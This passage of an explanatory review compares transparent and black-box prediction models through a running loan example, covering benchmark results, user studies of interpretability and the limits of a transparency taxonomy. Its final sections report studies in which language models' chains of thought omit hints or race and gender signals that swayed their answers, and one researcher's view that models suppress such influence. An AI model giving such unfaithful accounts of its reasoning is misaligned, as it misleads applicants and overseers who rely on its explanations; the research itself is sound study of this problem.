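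The study's own experiments are much larger. Billa and co-authors tested nine transparent methods on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where it predicts one of two categories. They count 16 methods, although four appear in both groups. The regression results showed a clear ranking, led by Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. No stable ranking emerged in classification, and a dataset's properties gave little guidance about which method would do best.

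The study mainly compares transparent models with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up a black box. But it suggests that a lender predicting default, which is a classification problem, should try several transparent models before concluding that transparency greatly reduces accuracy. Methods that search for very sparse models took significantly longer to train, which the study calls an "interpretability tax".

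In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 they considered realistic prediction problems with tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. They tested 16 models on these datasets, including a transparent one, the EBM, and an opaque one, LightGBM. The EBM is a GAM that usually also includes heatmaps for some pairs of features, and LightGBM is a widely used gradient boosting program.

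| Model | Transparent in the survey? | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | No | 1206 | 1532 |
| EBM | Yes, as a GAM | 1202 | 1292 |
| Random forest | No | 1000 | 1201 |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 856 | 919 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Yes | 456 | 684 |

"Tuned and ensembled" means the researchers tried up to 200 further settings for each model and combined the predictions of several versions. Most of LightGBM's lead over the EBM comes from this step, since the two performed almost equally well with default settings.

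The EBM predicted better than the random forest, which the survey says needs post-hoc explanation, but two other transparent families did much worse than both. In these results, then, predictive performance doesn't fall steadily as transparency increases. If the lender in the running example replaced its random forest with an EBM, its predictions might improve.

However, the table slightly overstates the EBM's performance as a transparent model, because the rating comes from an ensemble of models with different settings. An average of several GAMs is still a GAM when the output is a plain sum, as for house prices. For yes-or-no outcomes, averaging the predicted probabilities generally doesn't produce a GAM, so nobody could read the combined model from one set of curves. With the best single setting instead of an ensemble, the EBM's rating was 1236 and LightGBM's was 1450.

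### What a gap of 240 points means

Elo ratings come from chess. They depend only on who wins each contest, which here means which model has the lower error on a dataset. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to a win rate of 91%. LightGBM leads the EBM by 1532 − 1292 = 240 points, which gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.6)), or about 80%. We would therefore expect LightGBM to do better on four datasets out of five. Its rating would be the same whether it won by small margins or large ones.

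Erickson and colleagues also report a measure that takes into account the size of the differences in error. For each dataset, they calculate the percentage by which the best method's error is below a given model's. On average across datasets, the best method's error was 14.4% below the EBM's, 8.3% below LightGBM's, and 30.6% below that of linear and logistic regression.

These averages hide large differences between problems. Four of the datasets concern consumer credit. The scores below are AUCs for the tuned and ensembled models:

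| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Home equity credit lines | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Taiwanese credit card clients | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |

A difference of 0.002 in AUC means that one model correctly ranks two more pairs of borrowers in a thousand. The only larger gap is on the German data, where each model's score varied by about 0.02 between splits. Very large lenders may still care about two pairs in a thousand, but for most purposes the models are equally good.

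Logistic regression did worse, by up to 40 pairs in a thousand on the Taiwanese data. The transparent model in the lender example is a logistic regression. On data like these, the lender could improve its predictions considerably by switching to an EBM, which is also transparent.

The EBM trailed by much more on other datasets. Its typical error was about 33% higher than LightGBM's in predicting the noise of an aerofoil, 25% higher for a property of proteins, 23% higher for house prices in Miami and 18% higher for diamond prices. A lender could therefore use an EBM to predict default with almost no loss of accuracy and still have good reason to value the house with another method. The EBM also did worse on a classification task, predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon (an AUC of 0.807 against LightGBM's 0.845), and slightly better on a regression task, predicting healthcare expenses,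 so the type of task does not fully explain the difference.

This pattern broadly fits the conditions set out by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but those conditions are hard to check beforehand. The aerofoil dataset has only 1,503 cases, far fewer than most of the credit datasets, and a developer could not tell from its size that an EBM would do badly. In practice, developers find out whether a function is too complex for a transparent model by training both kinds and comparing them.

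### Interactions between features

Transparent models can lose accuracy when features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on others. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two biomarkers that predict a patient's risk only in combination. Many methods for building small models first discard any feature that isn't informative by itself, so they would discard both biomarkers.

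To make this concrete, suppose that half of all patients have each biomarker, independently, and that a patient is ill if they have exactly one of the two. Knowing about one biomarker leaves the risk at 50%, but knowing about both settles the matter. Krishnamoorthy measures this by

I(both; illness) − I(first; illness) − I(second; illness)

where I is the information that a feature gives about the outcome. Here the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the largest possible value for a yes-or-no outcome. The best-fitting GAM without pairs would give every patient a risk of 50%. An EBM could solve the problem with one heatmap, though Krishnamoorthy warns that it may overlook such a pair, because it looks for pairs that explain the errors left over by the single-feature curves.

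Now suppose there are three biomarkers and a patient is ill if they have an odd number of them. No pair is informative any more, so an EBM limited to pairs is again right only 50% of the time. A decision tree with eight leaves is also transparent and easy to follow, and it predicts every case correctly because it can represent the interaction among all three biomarkers. The tree is harder to find than to read, because a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing its first split.

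Krishnamoorthy's own method searches directly for informative pairs and limits the number of parts in the finished model. On 40 datasets, its average AUC was within 0.014 of tuned gradient boosting, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial tests of interactions, so this average doesn't describe ordinary data very well. The EBM was slightly more accurate across all 40 datasets but had a much larger set of tables to read. Krishnamoorthy's method also did worse on problems that depend on three or more features at once.

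### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have replaced gradient boosting as the strongest competitor on tabular data. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train in advance on a great many tables. The user gives it past cases together with the new one, and it returns a prediction without retraining. It is clearly not transparent in the survey's terms, because each prediction depends on all the past cases at once and on the network's parameters, which number 220 million in the core version of TabPFN-3.5.

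Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the top ten methods on the TabArena leaderboard were all either foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many models. The strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods and beat the best method that was not a foundation model in 96% of their contests. The best black box is therefore certainly more accurate on average than the best transparent model, and the gap has probably grown since 2025.

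A model's rating depends on its opponents and on the datasets, so only differences within one leaderboard, at one time, translate into expected win rates. For example, TabPFN-3.5 led TabFM, a rival foundation model, by 84 points, which means an expected win rate of about 62%. Subtracting the EBM's 1292 from a 2026 rating would be a poor measure of the new gap, because the leaderboard now includes many methods that did not exist when Erickson and colleagues calculated their ratings. Ratings from a different benchmark are even less comparable.

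Again, a high win rate is weak evidence about credit in particular. On the four credit datasets, TabICL, one of the foundation models in the 2025 study, beat the EBM's AUC by 0.001 to 0.004. The newer models may do better, but if a dozen methods have all reached an AUC of about 0.80 and no higher, the records probably don't contain much more information about who will default. Borrowers also lose their jobs or fall ill after the lender has made its decision, and the application can't include those later events.

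Small leads on TabArena are also an uncertain guide to how models will rank after conditions change. TabArena leaves out problems that require a split by time, and it tests models on random samples from the same data they learned from. A lender trains a model on past borrowers and applies it to future ones, by which time interest rates and employment may have changed. Prior Labs also tested its models on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes later cases and cases from new groups, such as another country. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks did best on the subsets with grouped, temporal and very large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors once the largest tables were left out.

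### Images and text

All of this concerns tables with meaningful columns. Erickson and colleagues excluded data that came from images, text or sound, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. A pixel has no meaning that a rule or a curve could use, and a short list of pixels wouldn't explain anything either.

Rudin proposes building transparency into the network. In one bird-recognition network, a final extra layer learns typical parts from the training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new picture, the network finds the regions that resemble these parts and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. The parts and similarities are therefore steps in the calculation rather than a later reconstruction of it. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from, though harder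 to train.

This is less transparent than a short rule list. A person can check the final sum and look at the matched parts, but earlier layers of the network determine what counts as similar, and those are as hard to read as before. The result shows that the last step of an image model can be readable with little loss of accuracy, but not that the whole model can be simple.

Many real files lie between these cases. A loan application might contain income and missed payments along with a paragraph about why the applicant needs the money. To give such text to a tabular model, developers usually have a neural network turn it into a list of numbers. The standard procedure in MulTaBench, a benchmark of tables that include text or images, reduces that list to 30 numbers. A lender could feed them into a GAM and plot a curve for each, but the model would no longer be decomposable because none of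 the numbers has a plain meaning.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Why should a simple model ever match a complicated one? Rudin's explanation is that most datasets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls this collection the *Rashomon set*. For a small tolerance ε, it contains

all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error found + ε

She argues that if the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes functions that a simpler function can approximate well. That simpler function may then belong to the set too. The three loan formulas from the discussion of GAMs, two of which needed only two features, are a small example.

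A large set is most likely when the data leave a lot of uncertainty, either because there are few cases or because the outcome depends on unrecorded factors. Rudin suggests that a practical sign of a large set is that very different algorithms perform about equally well. This was true of the home equity data, where boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and the EBM all had AUCs between 0.795 and 0.801. But on the aerofoil data, the typical error ranged from 1.07 for the best method to 1.94 for the EBM, so a tolerance small enough to be useful would exclude the EBM and most of its competitors.

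The argument is plausible but not conclusive. A set can contain many models but no simple ones if fitting the data well requires some complicated feature that they all share. Rudin herself writes that she "suspects" large sets are common and that interpretable models "often" exist. Even when the set contains a simple model, finding it may require solving a hard search problem of the kind CORELS was built for.

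Nobody can tell in advance whether an interpretable model will match a black box on a given task, so Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under both proposals, organisations would measure accuracy on the data in question instead of relying on a general claim about trade-offs. The comparison is reliable only if the interpretable model is built carefully, and a lender that prefers its black box could compare it with a carelessly built logistic regression.

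Two equally accurate models can also make different decisions. Models that each misclassify 20% of borrowers can disagree on as many as 40% of them if their errors fall on different people. A lender that replaces its random forest with an equally accurate EBM might therefore keep the same default rate but refuse some applicants whom the forest would have accepted.

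## Do people understand transparent models better?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability by what an audience understands, but they assign models to classes without testing anyone's understanding. According to their table, a person can work out the prediction of a simple decision tree without any mathematical background. They also call GAMs "understandable enough to make users feel confident" in applications such as finance. Experiments can test such claims and check whether people who feel confident have understood the model.

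Such experiments measure different abilities. A person who understands a model might be able to predict its output, spot its errors, judge when to rely on it, or know how to contest or change a result, and getting better at one of these doesn't guarantee getting better at the others. A loan officer mostly needs to spot errors and judge when to rely on the model, while a refused applicant needs to know what to dispute or change.

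### Predicting the model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 lay people in the US, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some of them saw its formula:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

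Others saw the same prediction without the formula. Half of the participants had this two-feature model, and the other half had one with eight features. The researchers chose almost all the apartments so that both models gave the same rounded prediction and only the presentation differed.

After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. Judging from the test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups, a large effect. In a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, the gap was about 1.0 standard deviations.

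People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. Eight weighted features are few for credit scoring, and this model would count as transparent under the survey's taxonomy. Lay people therefore benefited from seeing the formula only when it was very short.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* measures which parts of a formula people find difficult. The researchers sent an online quiz to university departments and shared it on social media, and 334 people answered eight multiple-choice questions each. Half of the questions were about a formula's output, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (about −41). The other half were about a formula's behaviour, such as whether it stays within limits as one variable changes.

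The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted a model to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × length − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Length is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include square roots and cosines, and a nesting is one of these applied directly to another. Adding a weighted feature to a sum lowers the score by 1.8 points, because it adds a constant, a variable, a multiplication and an addition. Taking the square root of a cosine lowers the score by 8.6 points more than the cosine alone, nearly as much as adding five weighted features.

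The model gives the lender's three-feature sum for the log-odds a score of 73.5. It gives the 200-feature version an impossible −281, so it can't be used for formulas much longer than those in the quiz. Even for short formulas, its average error was about 26%. The quiz also didn't include a black box for comparison, and many of the people it reached were students or academics, who may be better at algebra than most loan applicants.

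Post-hoc explanations might also teach people to predict a model's outputs. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* with 236 online participants, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. One group received no explanations, and the others received SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals or *interval counterfactuals*, which give a range for each feature instead of a single changed case.

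For the refused applicant, a counterfactual that uses ranges might be "no missed payments, an income of 28 to 32 thousand euros, and three to five years at the address". In the lender's logistic regression, even the least favourable combination in these ranges has log-odds of 0.42, so the lender would approve every combination. Unlike the ordinary counterfactual, this one allows for the years that pass while the applicant's record clears.

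Participants first saw 20 houses with the forest's prediction and their group's explanation, if any. For the next 20 houses, they guessed the prediction before seeing it. None of the three explanation groups did significantly better than the group without explanations.

### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people notice its mistakes. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overvalued at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who were shown a black box, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

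Participants also estimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Participants without a model gave better estimates than those with one, and those who saw a formula did worse than those who had a black box.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, people corrected the price more, and showing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Showing it also made no significant difference in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they heard about the model. A lender could similarly flag unusual applications and ask loan officers for their own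 view first, although the researchers say these ideas still need testing.

The formula did help the experiment's designers find the weakness. They spotted it by reading the weight on bathrooms, and they note that this would have been much harder with a black box. Transparency may therefore help experts looking for faults more than it helps lay people busy with another task.

Expertise does not always ensure understanding, though. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a trained model and a US census dataset with several planted faults. Six of them used plots from a GAM, and five used SHAP plots of a gradient boosting model with almost the same accuracy. On average they identified 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

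To create one of the faults, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another participant, who was using the GAM, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot accurately represented the model, but the data scientist took it as a fact about people's incomes.

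### Reading GAM and SHAP plots

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again randomly assigning them to GAM or SHAP plots. The GAM users were more accurate on four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature was third most important. They also felt more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. This is fairly direct evidence that experts can find a transparent model easier to read than a post-hoc explanation.

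However, the study compared two software packages that draw different plots of different models, so some of the GAM's advantage may come from the design of its plots. The researchers wanted to use the same model for both, but computing SHAP explanations for the GAM would have taken too long.

Few people in either group knew what the plots measured. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score on the axis meant in explanations of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for plots of a single feature. About half did not understand the score at all, and many of these thought it was the model's prediction or the true outcome. A data scientist who made this mistake with the lender's model might read the −1.8 for two missed payments as the applicant's final score, when it is only one term in the sum.

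### Trusting the model the right amount

On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the two-feature formula more closely than the eight-feature black box. In each of the first two experiments, the two groups differed by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant. The first experiment had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

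The third experiment used another measure, called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

This measure of reliance is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. Again, it did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. People also responded no differently when the researchers labelled the black box "Human Expert". Seeing the formula did not increase reliance where the model was good, but in three of the four experiments it increased reliance where the model was badly wrong.

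People's stated trust in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first experiment, participants reported more confidence in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the formula more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

Kaur and colleagues tested data scientists' trust by showing some of them nonsensical explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group found the model less reasonable, and GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But the group considered the model about as ready for deployment as those who saw the correct plots did. Across all groups, around two thirds rated the model on the "ready" side of the scale. People with more experience of machine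 learning read the plots more accurately and gave lower ratings.

In the house-price study, participants finally chose, for each of 30 houses, whether the AI's estimate or their own would count towards their chance of winning a prize. People who received interval counterfactuals chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than people without explanations. SHAP scores and ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, all groups relied on the AI most of the time and the difference disappeared.

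Choosing the AI more often was probably sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But Röber and colleagues used one model with fixed accuracy, so they can't tell whether interval counterfactuals would also make people rely on a bad model. For a loan officer, not relying on a bad model is an important part of trusting models appropriately.

The interval counterfactuals also helped people estimate the true price when they could see the prediction and the explanation. Their errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller, on a transformed scale, than those of the group without explanations. The reductions were 0.12 for ordinary counterfactuals and 0.10 for SHAP, but neither was significant. Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior, which is too strong because the three types of explanation did not differ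 significantly from one another.

According to Röber and colleagues, people in earlier research consistently reported finding ordinary counterfactuals useful or satisfying, but only some studies found that people then performed better. Röber and colleagues also cite a finding that just 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method tested it on users.

### Probabilities and natural frequencies

The survey's figures of 10% correct answers with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies appear to come from *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998). In that study, 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf estimated how likely a disease was after a positive test. The study did not involve lay people or regression models.

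*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes one such question. Colon cancer affects 0.3% of people, a test detects half of the cases, and 3% of healthy people test positive. When 24 experienced physicians given these percentages estimated the chance of cancer after a positive result, their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 received the same information as counts, and 16 of them gave the right answer, about 5%.

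The calculation is short with counts. Of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, and 15 of those test positive. About 300 of the 9,970 healthy people also test positive, so 15 of about 315 positive results are correct. Counts like these, called natural frequencies, help because they already reflect how common the disease is, so nobody has to combine three percentages.

Telling a loan applicant that "21 out of 100 people like you repay" instead of giving a probability of 0.21 would not have this benefit, because the applicant has no numbers left to combine. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people understand the output of a logistic regression better as a frequency than as a probability.

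### Contesting or changing a result

Participants in these experiments priced homes, answered questions about formulas, interpreted medical tests or inspected a model of other people's incomes. None of them was in the position of a refused applicant. The counterfactuals in the house-price study described how a house would have to differ for its predicted value to fall by €50,000, and participants used them only to estimate prices.

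The results on predicting a model's output are still relevant, because an applicant who can predict it can also work out how a change, such as a clean record, would affect the decision. But the evidence that lay people can predict a model's output from its formula comes from a formula with two features and no logarithms, after ten rounds of practice, which few loan applicants get.

Researchers could test this directly by giving people different explanations of the same refusal, asking each person to choose a change, and running the model to see whether that change leads to approval. To test whether an explanation helps people contest a decision, they could put a mistake in the file, such as somebody else's missed payment, and count how many people find it. The apartment experiments give some reason to expect that a long list of accurate weights would make such a mistake harder to notice.

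## What does the classification leave out?

The division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations concerns only whether people can explain an output by reading the model or need a separate method to explain it. Even with a full explanation of the estimated 0.21 probability of repaying, the applicant would not know why that number led to a refusal, or whether the lender was right to refuse.

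Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that using AI responsibly requires more than explanations, including privacy and fairness. Their survey also covers several matters that the classification leaves out, such as confidentiality.

### The decision around the model

The lender might set its cut-off by comparing what it gains when a borrower repays (G) with what it loses when a borrower defaults (L). Lending is profitable on average if

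p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the cut-off is 0.5. If a state guarantee later covers 80% of the lender's losses, L falls to a fifth of G and the cut-off falls to about 0.17. The applicant would then get the loan, although every weight and SHAP value would stay the same.

The weights also depend on how the lender got its data. Suppose its loan officers used to lend to people with two missed payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and nobody recorded the guarantees. These borrowers would have repaid more often than other people with the same history, so the model would treat missed payments too leniently. A reader can see the weight of −0.9 but can't tell what is wrong with it without knowing how the officers chose borrowers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make a related point about data science more broadly: people who share results should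 also share how they processed, cleaned and analysed the data.

The classification also leaves out the choice of what to predict. The short rule list that performed about as well as COMPAS predicts arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. A reader can apply the rules without learning why the designers chose arrest. A lender can similarly choose to predict late payments, defaults or profit. If it predicts profit, it might turn away a reliable borrower who would repay early and so pay little interest.

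The classification also does not distinguish between a loan officer who reads the whole file and overrules the model when it seems wrong and one who confirms every recommendation within seconds. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in hiring, says that AI hiring systems need interpretability across all stages of a decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and propose a record called "decision–action lineage". It follows a case from the source data to the effects of the action, with a minimum of information for each stage. The applicant's record might show which company reported the missed payments, when the model returned 0.21, and that an officer confirmed the refusal after twelve seconds.

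### Simple models that people can't see

Northpointe's COMPAS score is probably a simple weighted sum, which would count as transparent in the survey's table. But a defendant who can't see the weights is no better off than if the score came from a neural network.

Secrecy and complexity are separate sources of opacity because they have different remedies. Northpointe could end the secrecy by publishing its formula. Publishing all the parameters of a large neural network would also end its secrecy, but the network would be as hard to understand as before.

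Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observed in 2019 that research on explanations had paid little attention to confidentiality. A model may contain the results of years of work, and they cite evidence that outsiders can copy a model if they can submit inputs and see the outputs. The lender's regression would be easy to copy because it has only four unknown numbers, the constant and three weights. Someone who obtained the exact probabilities for four suitably different applicants could convert them to log-odds and solve four equations. Copying a large forest would take far more work. A company therefore has a commercial reason to hide its simple models, which are the easiest to explain.

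Explanations can also reveal a secret model. Two of the counterfactuals for the refused applicant lie exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval: an income of 62.5 thousand euros, or an income of 40 thousand with one missed payment. Sixteen years at the same address would be a third. Anyone who knew that the model was linear could work out from these three points exactly who gets a loan, though not the probabilities. The survey adds that explanations can help attackers. These attackers look for the smallest change to an input that alters the output, as a counterfactual search does.

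A lender that keeps a transparent model secret may still need post-hoc explanations, and it has a reason to limit them. European courts have since had to weigh trade secrets against people's right to an explanation.

### Explaining and justifying

An explanation tells us how an output came about, while a justification gives a good reason for acting on it. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) used large language models to approve or reject loan applications and scored how much each part of the application influenced the result. On the US data, the loan ID, an administrative number, had the most influence on most decisions. If those scores are right, they explain the decisions but don't justify them, because a loan ID is not a good reason to approve or reject a loan.

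Conversely, a loan officer might find sound reasons in the applicant's file to refuse the loan, even if nobody could work out what the lender's black-box model had computed.

The applicant's two missed payments subtract 1.8 from the log-odds. This justifies a refusal only if the applicant really missed the payments, missed payments predict default among people in similar circumstances, and it is fair to count them against this applicant. The lender can check the first two conditions against records. The third is less obvious if both payments fell due during a hospital stay, and no analysis of the model can settle it, however transparent the model is.

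The survey describes explainability as a capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness" in models. "Guarantee" is too strong, because an explanation can expose an unfair factor, but somebody still has to decide which factors are unfair. For example, an explanation could have shown applicants to the London medical school how its program used their surnames. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) defines justification separately. It calls a system interpretable if people can understand its process, and accountable if it is expected to justify its outcomes and behaviour. The definition leaves open who judges whether a justification is good enough, and a later proposal for "justifiable" AI in credit addresses that question.

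### Systems missing from the table

The eleven families in the survey's table are mostly used to predict an outcome from past cases with known outcomes. Clustering algorithms sort cases into groups by similarity, with no outcome to predict. A lender might sort its customers into five groups and offer each group a different loan. If the algorithm assigns people to the group with the nearest centre, a customer can easily check the distances. But no record of past outcomes can show that five was the right number of groups, or that the groups correspond to anything real.

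The survey's table has no row for reinforcement learning, although the text mentions a few studies of it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Suppose a lender uses it to adjust credit limits every month. The system might raise a customer's limit because of what that allows it to do in later months, so a score for each of today's inputs would leave out much of the reason.

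Many systems are chains of models. In an example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), one model rejects a loan application, SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed, and a language model turns the results into text. The applicant's credit score of 580 has a SHAP value of −0.35, the income of $28,000 has −0.25 and the debt of $10,000 has −0.15. In that text, the credit score is the most influential factor. But a credit score is usually the output of another company's model, and the explanation doesn't cover how that model produced it.

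The wording can also add claims that the earlier steps don't support. When the applicant in the example asks about a higher income, the reply is that income's SHAP value would probably become less negative or even positive. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP value alone can't show what a change in income would do. The table could classify each model in this chain, but it would miss this mistake, which arises between the models.

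### A language model's account of itself

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks, usually with billions of parameters, that produce text piece by piece. The survey's taxonomy would class them as models that need post-hoc explanation. It does not cover the case where a lender pastes an application into an LLM, asks for a decision, and gets a fluent reason along with it.

If the model writes "refuse" first and the reason second, the reason is what the survey calls a text explanation, and it is clearly post-hoc. A *chain of thought* is harder to classify because the model writes it before the answer. Reasoning models are LLMs trained to write long chains of this kind. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a two-step process in which the model writes a chain c from an input x, then produces the answer from x and c together.

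A language model's chain of thought is part of the calculation that produces its answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found evidence of this when they had LLMs screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With a description of the company Meta in the prompt, three commercial models favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9% when they answered only yes or no. There was no measurable difference when they had to reason first, an effect that an explanation written after the decision couldn't have had.

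A chain of thought does not fix a model's answer the way the path through a decision tree fixes its result. The answer also depends directly on the input, so a name on a résumé can affect the answer directly, or influence the text without being mentioned in it. A chain of thought is thus neither a transparent model nor a post-hoc explanation. Treating it as a text explanation is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that it is faithful.

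### How often the text names what mattered

A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, researchers check whether its text mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

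A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Final answers are usually much shorter, which may explain some of the gap, and a text can contain a keyword without admitting any influence. The gap still matters to an applicant, who would probably see only the final answer.

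These rates depend on how researchers judge the texts. Young had previously classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test. A short text can't describe everything a large network computes, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They tested three small models on questions that require several steps of reasoning, and at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful by the hint test. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains, and in one setting for 60%, so those chains had contributed to the answer. Further tests showed that a chain can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

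They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it came close to 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra samples made little difference. Even the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each chain mentions the hint with probability q, the chance for 16 chains is

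1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

which is already 0.89 when q is only 0.13. A refused applicant gets one explanation, not sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the text played no part in the answer, but an account that leaves out the deciding factor will mislead the applicant whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

Hiring is a more realistic test than hints. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the bias returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A keyword search and a review by another LLM found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. The researchers then examined a reasoning model, Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the reasoning never mentioned either.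 Chance may explain a few of these reversals, but not the overall gap.

A model's chain of thought sometimes shows bias openly, but on the whole it is a poor guide to whether the answer is biased. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared decisions about pairs of people who differed in a protected characteristic, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning created about five times as many new biased pairs as it resolved, and in one case from US census data, the text showed the gender bias openly. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) annotated 257 chains of thought by hand and found that openly biased statements were one of several behaviours that accompanied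 biased answers.

### Using the text to predict other decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. This is close to what a refused applicant needs. They had 18 LLMs make yes-or-no judgements, mostly about people described by a few features, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. Other LLMs then predicted each model's answer for a similar person, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The measure is

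(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% achieves a third of the possible gain. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37%. They can't reach 100%, because a model's answers vary from run to run. For one model, the researchers put the ceiling at about 78%, and its explanations achieved 36%.

Most of this gain came from the sort of reason that any capable model would give. When the researchers replaced the model's own explanation with one from a different LLM that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop was consistent across model families, so models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack.

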